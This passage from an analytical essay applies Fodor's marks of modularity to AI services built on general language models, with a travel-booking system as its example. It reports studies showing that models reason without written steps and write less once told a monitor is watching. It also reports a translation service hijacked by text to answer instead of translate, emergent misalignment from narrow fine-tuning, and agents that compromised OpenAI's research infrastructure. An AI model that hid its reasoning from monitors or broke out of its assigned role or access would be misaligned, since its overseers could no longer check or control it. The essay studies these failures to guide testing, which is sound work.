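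Some researchers have studied written reasoning by giving a model a question and a hint, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued that the hints in an earlier Anthropic test were so simple that a model did not need to write about them. Its researchers made 131 hints of varying difficulty and attached them to maths problems that the models could not otherwise solve. In 21,272 runs, the hint was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. The researchers found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the hint.

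METR also built an automatic detector that read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the runs that did not. However, the researchers had used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and were concerned that it might also have made the models mention the clues more often.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one translation in a thousand is deliberately softened, and a detector performs as well on translations as METR's did on maths. Out of 10,000 translations, it would catch nearly all of the ten bad ones and wrongly flag about 380 good ones, so only about one alarm in forty would be real. That many false alarms might be acceptable if a second service can check each flagged clause for a fraction of a cent, but not if a person has to read them all.

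What the caller can see also depends on which text it receives. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to twelve open-weight reasoning models and examined 10,506 cases in which the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Keywords related to the hint appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An orchestrator that received only the answers would therefore see such keywords in about a third of cases, compared with 88% if it also received the reasoning.

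The models differed greatly. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. The keyword method is crude, though. It misses paraphrases, as Young acknowledges, and may count words such as "pattern" or "evaluation" that appear in a long text for unrelated reasons. Some models may also have reached the suggested wrong answer on their own, in which case there was no influence to mention.

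Written steps that mention the right fact may still not have produced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how much sixteen models' answers depended on individual steps. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. This is roughly what METR's result suggests, because written steps are most revealing when the model needs them.

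### What models can now do without writing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, the institute published its test results in a technical report. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

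According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. METR's reassuring result applies to tasks that a model cannot do without writing, and there are now fewer such tasks.

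Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. The team calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but still concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

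AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Monitoring helps with an orchestrator that would have to plan a fraud over many steps, but much less with a translation service, because a model can soften a clause with hardly any reasoning and may never need to write down why.

### Carruthers on hiding and changing

Carruthers requires a module's inner steps to be inaccessible to other systems, though he does not require modules to be encapsulated. The abstract of his *Massively Modular Models of Mind* describes a mind made of many distinct systems "with internal processing that is inaccessible elsewhere". He argues that evolution builds complex organisms a little at a time, which works only if one part can change without disrupting the others. If a second part used the first part's inner steps, any change to those steps could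 disrupt it. So for parts to change separately, their inner steps must be inaccessible to one another.

Programmers hide the inner workings of components for much the same reason. Suppose the orchestrator in the travel composite reads the translation service's reasoning and warns the user whenever it finds the words "legal term". If the developer then releases a version that translates better but reasons more tersely, the warnings stop because those words no longer appear.

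But this shows only that other parts should not depend on a service's inner steps. A general monitor could still read the steps of any module, and each module could change without disrupting the others as long as none needed the monitor's reports to do its ordinary work. Carruthers could reply that the monitor would have to understand every module's private code and keep up with every change to it, and that the benefit might never have been large enough for such a monitor to evolve.

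That reply is plausible for brains, and for a monitor that reads activations, since retraining a network may change how it represents a concept. It is weaker for services that reason in natural language, because a monitor can read them all in the same way. General monitors like this already exist. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is typical for one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning. Such a monitor can keep working after the translation service is updated, as long as the new version still writes down what matters.

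A monitor can still affect separability if the service knows about it. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once the company told them a monitor was watching. In that case, the monitor is part of w, the information from elsewhere in the composite. A tester should therefore run the fixed-request test both with and without telling the service about the monitor.

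## Domain specificity: narrow services built from general models

Domain specificity, the first mark on Fodor's list, concerns what a system will work on. Fodor explains it as the range of questions a system answers, and adds in brackets the range of inputs it analyses, as though the two were the same. Carruthers and others define it instead by the range of inputs that switch the system on. The domains are small on either account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists colour perception, sentence parsing and face recognition among Fodor's examples, so a domain is usually narrower than a whole sense such as sight.

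People divided the mind by subject matter long before Fodor. Franz Joseph Gall, an anatomist working around 1800, proposed one faculty for music and another for mathematics. Samuels points out that both might produce judgements, but about different things.

A face recogniser is narrow whether one counts questions or inputs, since only faces go in and the only question is whose they are. The choice matters for the translation service in the travel composite, which accepts text about anything, from cancellation terms to the breakfast room, but is supposed to answer only the question of what that text says in English.

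A service's purpose is also distinct from its abilities. A service has a narrow role if its developer gives it only one kind of task, and a narrow competence if it can't do much else. A retired surgeon who drives a taxi has a narrow role but a wider competence, since she could still treat a passenger who collapsed. Fodor had little need for this distinction, because a face recogniser as he describes it has no other abilities.

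### Drexler's translation example

In 2019 Drexler expected AI systems built for narrow roles to have narrow competences. He argued that every ability takes up training time and space in the model, so a developer who optimises a system for one task on a limited budget will leave the other abilities out. An efficient translation system, he wrote, will never plan a vehicle's path. He concluded that competences far from a system's task would be "reliably absent".

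Drexler did not think that a translation system's knowledge had to be as narrow as its task, and he expected developers to keep adding knowledge. Google's translation systems of the time already learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. In its multilingual systems, sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal representations, whatever the language. The systems still performed a bounded task, which Drexler describes as a function from one string of characters to another. Knowledge of history made such a system better at translating history books, but the system could use that knowledge only for translation.

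However, the description "string to string" does little to bound a task, since it also fits chatbots and systems that write computer programs. Training on sentences paired with their translations limited the translation systems of 2019 to translation. Drexler gives much the same explanation, calling task focus a natural consequence of training for a specific task.

By 2023 he had revised his expectation that specialised systems would provide specialised services, because large language models showed that a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought developers could restrict such a model to one task through prompting and further training, and described the resulting focus as flawed but bounded.

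The weak point in the cost argument seems to be that it prices each service separately. Suppose a specialised system costs c to build, while a general model costs G to build once and then a smaller amount, a, to adapt to each service. For n services, the general model is cheaper if

G + na < nc, that is, if n > G/(c − a).

Suppose a general model costs 100 million euros to build and 10,000 to adapt to each service, while a separate narrow model costs 1 million per service. The general model is then cheaper overall once it supports at least 102 services. A company that rents the model pays only a fraction of the building cost, so renting may be cheaper even for its first service. The model's off-task abilities cost that company nothing extra to build, and removing them would take additional work. A large model uses more computing on each request, but the higher running costs have not stopped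 companies from using general models for narrow jobs.

Google switched Google Translate to its general Gemini models in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, users could then get it to answer a text instead of translating it. The service's role was still to turn one string into another, but the model behind it could now do much more than translate, and the role did not fully prevent it from doing so. This does not refute Drexler's claim that broad knowledge is compatible with a bounded task, since he made it about systems trained only to translate. But it is no longer safe to infer what a translation service can do from its job.

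### Roles set by a prompt

The easiest way to give a general model a narrow role is to describe the role in its standing instructions. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 roles, each listing what the model should handle and what it must refuse. They then asked 3,351 factual exam questions unrelated to any of the roles, all of which the model should have refused.

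In English, Alibaba's Qwen-3 (235 billion parameters) accepted fewer than 1% of these questions instead of refusing them. Google's Gemma-3 (27 billion) accepted about 6%, Meta's Llama-3.3 (70 billion) 30%, and the small Llama-3.1 (8 billion) about 75%. If a domain is the range of inputs that switch a system on, a service built on that Llama-3.1 model is hardly domain specific, however narrow its instructions.

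Some models made the opposite mistake. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral refused 99.9% of the off-topic questions but also refused 27% of the questions within its role. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. The spread between models is more informative because it shows that two services with identical instructions can differ greatly in what they accept. A developer who swaps the model under a service therefore needs to test again which questions the service accepts.

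### Narrow training with broad effects

A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, showed that this can affect the model's behavior well beyond that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment on it. The model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

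The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harmfulness and filtered out the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% when the researchers fine-tuned the more capable GPT-4.1. They call this emergent misalignment.

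Three control experiments help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so coding practice alone was not responsible. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but they did not show the effect either. The most telling control used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a security class, and this produced no comparable misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent the examples imply as well as to their content.

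Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found a gap in that last control. When they added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples did give misaligned answers. They found the same pattern after common remedies, such as diluting the bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. But when the researchers asked for each answer formatted as a Python string, the way it might appear in a program, the rate was 22% with 20% insecure code in the mixture and 25% with 90%. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove the effect either.

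Testing a service alone can give misleading results. A tester is likely to ask questions in ordinary prose, whereas an orchestrator often requests answers in a format that a program can read. The service could therefore behave well in the test and badly in the composite, even if it consults nothing outside the request. It would be fully encapsulated but still not separable, because requests in the composite contain a cue that the test requests lacked.

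### How far the effect reaches

How often narrow training spreads like this depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test items from the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, they score the change as

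Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the model used up. A model that deceived in 10% of cases before and scored 0.5 would deceive in 55% afterwards.

The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored near zero, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the high scores. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left part of it untouched in 48 of its 64 layers, so its low score may not mean that it is resistant.

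The choice of test questions matters too. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original experiment, yet their rate of discriminatory answers had gone up. A developer who used only those eight questions would have missed the increase.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the phenomenon is brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the apparent improvement came from a difference in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. These results are a good reason to doubt that the effect is permanent, or that it is easy to reverse. They are less reassuring for a tester, because it is hard to vouch for a service whose general behaviour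 depends on the length of its training examples.

Other researchers have tried to predict the spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterwards. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a behaviour spreads less the further its training context is from the model's default persona, its usual manner as an assistant. The measure ranks training contexts but does not predict how far a behaviour will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds a roughly linear relationship between how much a model learns a behaviour in training and how much it shows that behaviour elsewhere. Training only the later layers of the network reduced the slope for unsafe behaviour. A developer could use these results to choose a safer way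 to fine-tune, but would still have to test the outcome.

A tester who has the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model can look for side effects directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of such pairs on the first few words of random web text. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI investigator that could see these differences identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. But in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, diluting the bad examples also kept standard questions from revealing the misalignment, so a model without traces may still have a problem.

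### A system trained for one task

A protein-structure predictor is narrow in a way that none of these services is. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's amino acid sequence, written in an alphabet of twenty letters, and returns the positions of the protein's atoms. Its developers trained it only for that task, so no input can make it do a different one. If a user enters the word CANCEL, the system treats it as a chain of six amino acids, beginning with cysteine and alanine. Drexler's 2019 expectation holds completely for this system.

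AlphaFold 2, though, can be domain specific without being encapsulated, like the face recogniser that uses its owner's beliefs. It normally works from related sequences that its software finds in large databases, so a new version of a database can change its prediction for the same protein.

Few services can be this narrow and still do their jobs well. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) observes that the most competent systems in any particular domain are now general ones. This fits translation, where a system that knew nothing about hotels would make mistakes translating a hotel's cancellation terms, though protein structure looks like an exception. Cutting down a general model is also difficult. Skills are not neatly separated within a network, so pruning, which removes some of the network's components, cannot precisely keep the wanted skills and delete the rest. In the paper's tentative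 comparison, pruning was still a better way to produce small, narrow models than training them from scratch.

### The narrowness that a tester needs

Let t be the text that a service receives and q₀ the question that its developer wants answered about every text, such as what it says in English. Let h(q, t) be the answer that the underlying model gives to question q about text t. The tester needs the service to compute

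f(t) = h(q₀, t) for every t.

If a text t can change the question, the service instead computes h(q(t), t), where q(t) is the question the model ends up answering. Her results then hold only for texts that leave the question at q₀. AlphaFold 2 meets this condition because it can answer only one question, but a translation service built on a general model meets it only as long as something prevents the text from changing the question.

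Separability therefore requires that a service keep to a narrow role in use, not that its model have only narrow abilities. If the translation service always translates, it doesn't matter that the same model could also write a sonnet or plan a route. The condition also limits how much emergent misalignment matters. Fine-tuning may have changed h for many other questions, but those changes do not affect the service's output while it answers only q₀. They matter when a text moves the service off its question, or when the training has also changed its answers to q₀.

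A tester can measure how reliably a service keeps to its role by sending it n requests that fall outside that role. If the service's true failure rate on such requests is p, it will correctly refuse all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 3,000 refusals without a failure, the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A translation service should translate an off-topic question rather than refuse it, so the tester would count a failure each time it answered the question instead.

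The calculation applies only to requests like the ones the tester tried, so she should take some of them from the composite itself, with the orchestrator's usual wording and output format. The calculation doesn't cover text written deliberately to shift the question, because its author will look for the rare case that works. In the travel composite, the hotels write the cancellation terms, and neither the tester nor the developer chooses the hotels.

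A general model's broad competence matters most when a service built from it stops keeping to its narrow role. When a protein predictor fails, it returns a wrong structure, and a biologist who knows this can plan for it. A translation service built from a general model could return anything the model can write if it leaves its role, so a tester who has found a failure rate of 0.1% still doesn't know what the failures will look like.

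## Mandatory operation, speed and shallow outputs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups mandatory operation with speed and shallow outputs, and calls systems with all three "fast, cheap, and out of control", a phrase from the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

### How encapsulation explains the three marks

Encapsulation helps explain all three marks. Vision has no access to what the viewer wants, so she cannot see a furnished room as flat patches of colour, however hard she tries. Vision also has little information to search, which makes it fast and limits its output.

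Fodor's evidence for speed includes speech shadowing, in which a person repeats aloud what she hears while the speaker is still talking. She typically lags by about 250 milliseconds, which is about one syllable at the normal rate of about four syllables a second. Fodor thought the syllable was the smallest stretch of sound that a listener can reliably identify. If so, she could hardly be faster.

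In another experiment, people had to match a description to one of a rapid series of pictures. They were right 70% of the time when each picture appeared for 125 milliseconds, and 96% of the time at 167 milliseconds. These are viewing times, and the visual system may take longer to process each picture, though Fodor's rough limit of half a second allows for that.

Shallowness is the least clear of the three. For Carruthers, a shallow output involves no concepts at all, but Fodor suggests that vision might deliver concepts such as DOG and CHAIR. Fodor does rule out concepts like PROTON, which are too specific and take too much computation. A physicist looking at a particle's track in a cloud chamber sees a thin white line, and needs a lot of theory to conclude that a proton made it.

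Encapsulation makes speed and shallow outputs likely but doesn't guarantee either. A chess program is fully encapsulated because it uses only the position on the board and its own code, yet it can search for hours before it returns a move because the search requires so much computation.

### Whether a service can decline

Read literally, Fodor's criterion of mandatory operation is trivial for software to meet. A language model that receives a text always computes some output, even if that output is a refusal. The useful part of the criterion is that the wider system's goals don't affect whether a part does its job.

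Let A be the event that a service performs its task on request x, and let g be the goals held elsewhere in the composite, which are part of w. The core condition is then

P(A | x, s, g) = P(A | x, s, g′) for all g and g′.

An encapsulated service isn't affected by anyone else's goals, but what is in its own store, s, may still cause it to refuse to run. Fodor's inference from encapsulation to mandatory operation works for the human parser because nothing in the parser's store would cause a refusal. A language model may have learned in training to refuse certain requests, and it can still refuse them when encapsulated because what it learned is in s.

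Suppose a hotel near a shooting range mentions rifles in its terms, and the translation service refuses to translate that paragraph whoever asks. The service's operation isn't mandatory, but the service is still separable, because a tester who submits the paragraph gets the same refusal as the orchestrator. If the service translated the paragraph only when the orchestrator's notes mentioned a sports club, a test without the notes would wrongly suggest that the orchestrator would be refused too.

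A classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories, is much closer to Fodor's picture. Suppose the bank behind the payment service uses one to label each purchase "pass" or "review". The classifier can't refuse or ask what the purchase is for. It will also label a garbled record as confidently as a good one, so another program has to check the records first. A language-model service could report that the record makes no sense.

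Such a service can also request information before it finishes. If the translation service queries the orchestrator to check whether the guest has already paid, the answer comes from the orchestrator's store. Under the rule about inputs, this is fetched information, so the service is not encapsulated. A developer can avoid the problem by making the service end the call with its query. The orchestrator then sends a new request that includes the answer. A tester can try such requests like any others, provided the service keeps no data from the first call.

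A service that changes its plan is harder to deal with. For example, a search service that finds no hotel within the price limit might look for apartments instead. Whether that helps depends on what the user wants, so the service needs information about her goals to do it well, and a tester then has to cover many different users.

A system whose operation is mandatory, and which ignores other goals, can still be easy to stop. A person cannot choose to see a room as patches of colour, but she can close her eyes. An operator can likewise cut off a service from outside, whatever the service takes into account. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a large-scale example. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, and later restored it with more restrictions.

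### Counting steps instead of seconds

How many seconds a service takes is weak evidence about whether it is separable, because a faster chip can run the same computation in less time. The number of steps it takes is better evidence, especially the number of steps at which it can read something from outside the service.

A neural network classifier typically needs one forward pass, in which the input goes through a fixed series of layers. It can't fetch more information during that pass. A language model that reasons in writing makes a new pass for every word or piece of a word, often thousands, and each pass takes in the text so far. It can still be encapsulated if its only inputs are the request and the text it has written. An agent alternates between such passes and calls to tools, and any call may bring in information from elsewhere in the composite.

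Suppose that each outside reading can turn out in m ways and that the service takes at most n readings. A single request can then lead to as many as

mⁿ

different histories. With two possible results per reading, ten readings allow 1,024 histories and forty allow more than a trillion. A tester could work through the first number by machine, but she could only sample from the second.

A time limit can even make a service less separable. If the translation service has to answer within two seconds and shares a machine with the search service, a burst of searches may cut its reasoning short and change the translation. The search service would then affect the result without passing on any information. A limit on the number of reasoning steps stops the reasoning at the same point however busy the machine is, although users will care more about how long they wait.

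Drexler's definition of a service includes bounded time and resources, and he argues that restricting the resources and information that cross a system's boundary constrains what it can do. For a service to be separable, the limit also has to be the same in testing and in use. A search service that passed its tests with a limit of 50 tool calls may behave quite differently with 500.

### How long services run in late 2026

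Some AI services now run for a very long time by Fodor's standards. In its September report, OpenAI estimated that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human workday, which is possible because researchers often run several agents at once. Spending is another measure of resources, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest bills for coding agents at $23,000 a day.

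Most published figures on task length instead measure how long a task would take a person. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), uses this measure. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered more than the length, with 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that runs models for users.

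According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. An intervention brings in outside information partway through a task, so testing the agent by itself would not show whether it could have succeeded without the help.

METR uses human working time too. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) gave horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. The problem has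 continued, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

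Benchmark results may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two at a success rate of 80%. Extrapolating METR's results gives the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI.

The models seem to do far better on tests than in the workplace, which is roughly the gap one would expect if they were not separable. But Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks. If so, the requests themselves differ, and even a fully encapsulated service could show the same gap. Some of the requests may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

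### From a label to a plan

The services in the travel composite could give outputs of very different depth. One that reads cancellation terms might return a label such as "refundable", "non-refundable" or "hotel decides", a score from 0 to 100 for how strict the terms are, or a paragraph explaining them. A plan would be deeper still, such as to book the second hotel now, check the first again on Thursday, and cancel whichever is more expensive before the Friday deadline.

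Shallow outputs are easier to test. If a service can return only one of three labels or one of 101 scores, a tester can send each possible output to the orchestrator and see what the orchestrator does next. There are far too many possible paragraphs or plans to try, and the tester would also have to judge whether two differently worded plans are equivalent.

The two parts of shallowness, little computation and limited content, can occur separately in software. Deciding whether a clause is "non-refundable" under Portuguese consumer law might take a long search through court decisions, even though the answer is one of three labels. A program that retrieves a ready-made thirty-page contract by its number does almost no computing, yet its output is long and specific.

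Speed and shallow outputs also do not always occur together. GPT-6 Astra can solve hard mathematics problems without written working, which is an example of deep output from relatively few steps. In Fodor's terms, it is as if a glance could deliver the concept PROTON. An agent that investigated a suspicious payment for three hours and returned only "declined" would be slow but have a shallow output.

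*Modularity in Cognition: Framing the Debate* observes that later writers have treated Fodor's list as a diagnostic checklist. The bank's classifier could score well on it, since it labels every purchase, takes a fraction of a second and outputs only "pass" or "review". But if it also reads the orchestrator's notes, it isn't separable, because a remark that the user is in a hurry could change the label.

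Its shallow output does limit how it can go wrong. The notes can only turn a "pass" into a "review" or the reverse, and a tester can check in advance how the composite handles both. But she can't assume the damage will be small, because a single wrong "pass" can let a thief charge four nights in Lisbon to somebody else's card.

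## Selective breakdown and dedicated parts: what services on one model share

Two of Fodor's marks, characteristic breakdown and fixed neural architecture, concern the parts a system runs on. A system is dissociable if it can fail while other systems keep working. People with prosopagnosia can't recognise faces, and people with agrammatism lose complex grammar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each disorder occurs in people whose minds are otherwise normal.

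A single patient of this kind is weak evidence, because faces may be harder to recognise than chairs, so that mild damage to one general system affects faces first. A double dissociation, in which one patient loses only the first ability and another loses only the second, is more convincing.

A system is strongly localised if it runs on a fairly limited set of circuits, not necessarily adjacent, and those circuits do nothing else. The second condition is hard to meet. Michael Anderson argued in 2010 that brains routinely reuse circuits for different purposes. Broca's area, for example, is known for its role in language but also contributes to planning and recognising actions. Two abilities that share most of their circuits can still dissociate if each depends on a part that the other doesn't need.

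### Finding the neurons behind a task

Researchers can look for both properties inside a language model, where they can disable any part and then restore it. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda did this with six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In people, each domain depends mainly on a different brain network.

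The researchers wanted to know which neurons each task depends on. A neuron is a small unit that computes a single activation. Replacing the activations one at a time would take more than a million runs, one per neuron, so they used a shortcut called attribution patching.

The method starts with pairs of nearly identical problems that have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The model processes both, and the researchers record each neuron's activation just before the answer: z for the original problem and z′ for the alternative. They then calculate the gradient g, which measures how much a slight rise in that activation would increase the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative one. The neuron's score is

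(z − z′) × g,

added up over all the pairs in the task. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for the first sum and 0.5 for the second, and g is 0.4. Its score for this pair is 0.6. A neuron with the same activations but a gradient of zero scores nothing, because it responds to the difference between the sums without affecting the answer.

For each task, the researchers selected the top-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both divided by the number selected for at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

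If each list has 2,000 neurons, those percentages mean about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Two random lists would share about two. The domains are therefore clearly distinct, but they share far more neurons than they would by chance.

The scores only estimate a neuron's effect, so the researchers also ran ablations, which disable parts of a network to see what stops working. They selected the top neurons for one task. Then, while the model did a different task, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones they would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Ablating language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on non-language tasks.

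The researchers also asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they disabled its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they disabled its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. This is a double dissociation, but only in a single example.

### How firm the separation is

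Differences in vocabulary between the tasks are unlikely to fully explain why the domains separate. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a small early model that can handle the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. Language still separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts also recovered the four domains less accurately than grouping them by shared neurons.

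The size of the ablation effect depends partly on the method. Giving a neuron its activation from the alternative problem pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points. Giving the same neurons their average activations lowered it by only 8.0 points, but tasks in other domains still lost less than a point. The result was weakest for social reasoning, with a drop of 7.9 points inside the domain and 2.0 outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

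The separation also weakens as the lists get longer. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but the result suggests that many neurons with smaller effects serve several domains. The study is therefore good evidence of dissociation but poor evidence of strong localisation, which requires circuits that serve only one domain.

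### Mixed results from other methods

Earlier studies had more mixed results. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues borrowed a method from brain imaging called a localiser. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. Setting the top 1% of these units to zero badly damaged the models' language. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". A similar localiser for demanding reasoning worked in only three of ten models, and one for social understanding worked in only four.

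*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested the reasoning and social localisers on sixteen models. Disabling the selected units did no more harm than disabling random ones, and disabling the mathematics units hurt social reasoning more than disabling the social units did.

Model size can't explain the conflict with Han and colleagues, because the two studies have at least three models in common. The method of selecting units probably matters more. A localiser finds units that are more active on one kind of text, whether or not the answer depends on them, whereas attribution patching also requires that the answer depend on them.

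In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) raised a related objection to the language result. Some units have activations up to twenty times larger than others in the same layer, and a localiser is likely to select them. Setting these units to zero can badly impair a model, whatever the units normally do.

Their own study searched five smaller models for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that could still do most of a task when the researchers disrupted everything else. Circuits for two tasks of linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject, had a median overlap of 15%. The median was 11% when one of the two circuits was instead for a task that required reasoning or factual knowledge, so there was no clear language region. Circuits were somewhat better at replacing others of the same kind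 than those of the other kind, which the team took as a sign of partial separation.

Specialisation can also be narrower than a whole domain. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) identified units for 67 features of English grammar in seven models and found that different types of grammatical agreement use the same units. For a translation service, separation between languages matters more. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that disabling a core shared by all languages disrupted a model generally, while disabling parts specific to one language did more limited damage.

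The choice of measure can change which language appears to have its own parts. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), disabling neurons selected for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but the corresponding test for English was inconclusive in 12 of them. A different measure of neuron importance reversed the asymmetry. An engineer who wants to repair a service's Portuguese without affecting its English therefore shouldn't rely on a single measure.

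### What a specialised part can read

None of these experiments shows that the specialised parts are encapsulated. An ablation shows which abilities depend on a part's output, while encapsulation is a limit on what information the part can use. If a firm's only bookkeeper reads every letter that comes into the office, she is not encapsulated. Her job is still dissociable, because if she falls ill, the accounts stop and everything else continues.

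Specialised neurons are in much the same position. In a transformer, the design behind these models, each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later components read from that total. As Hanna and colleagues explain, the input to a component v is

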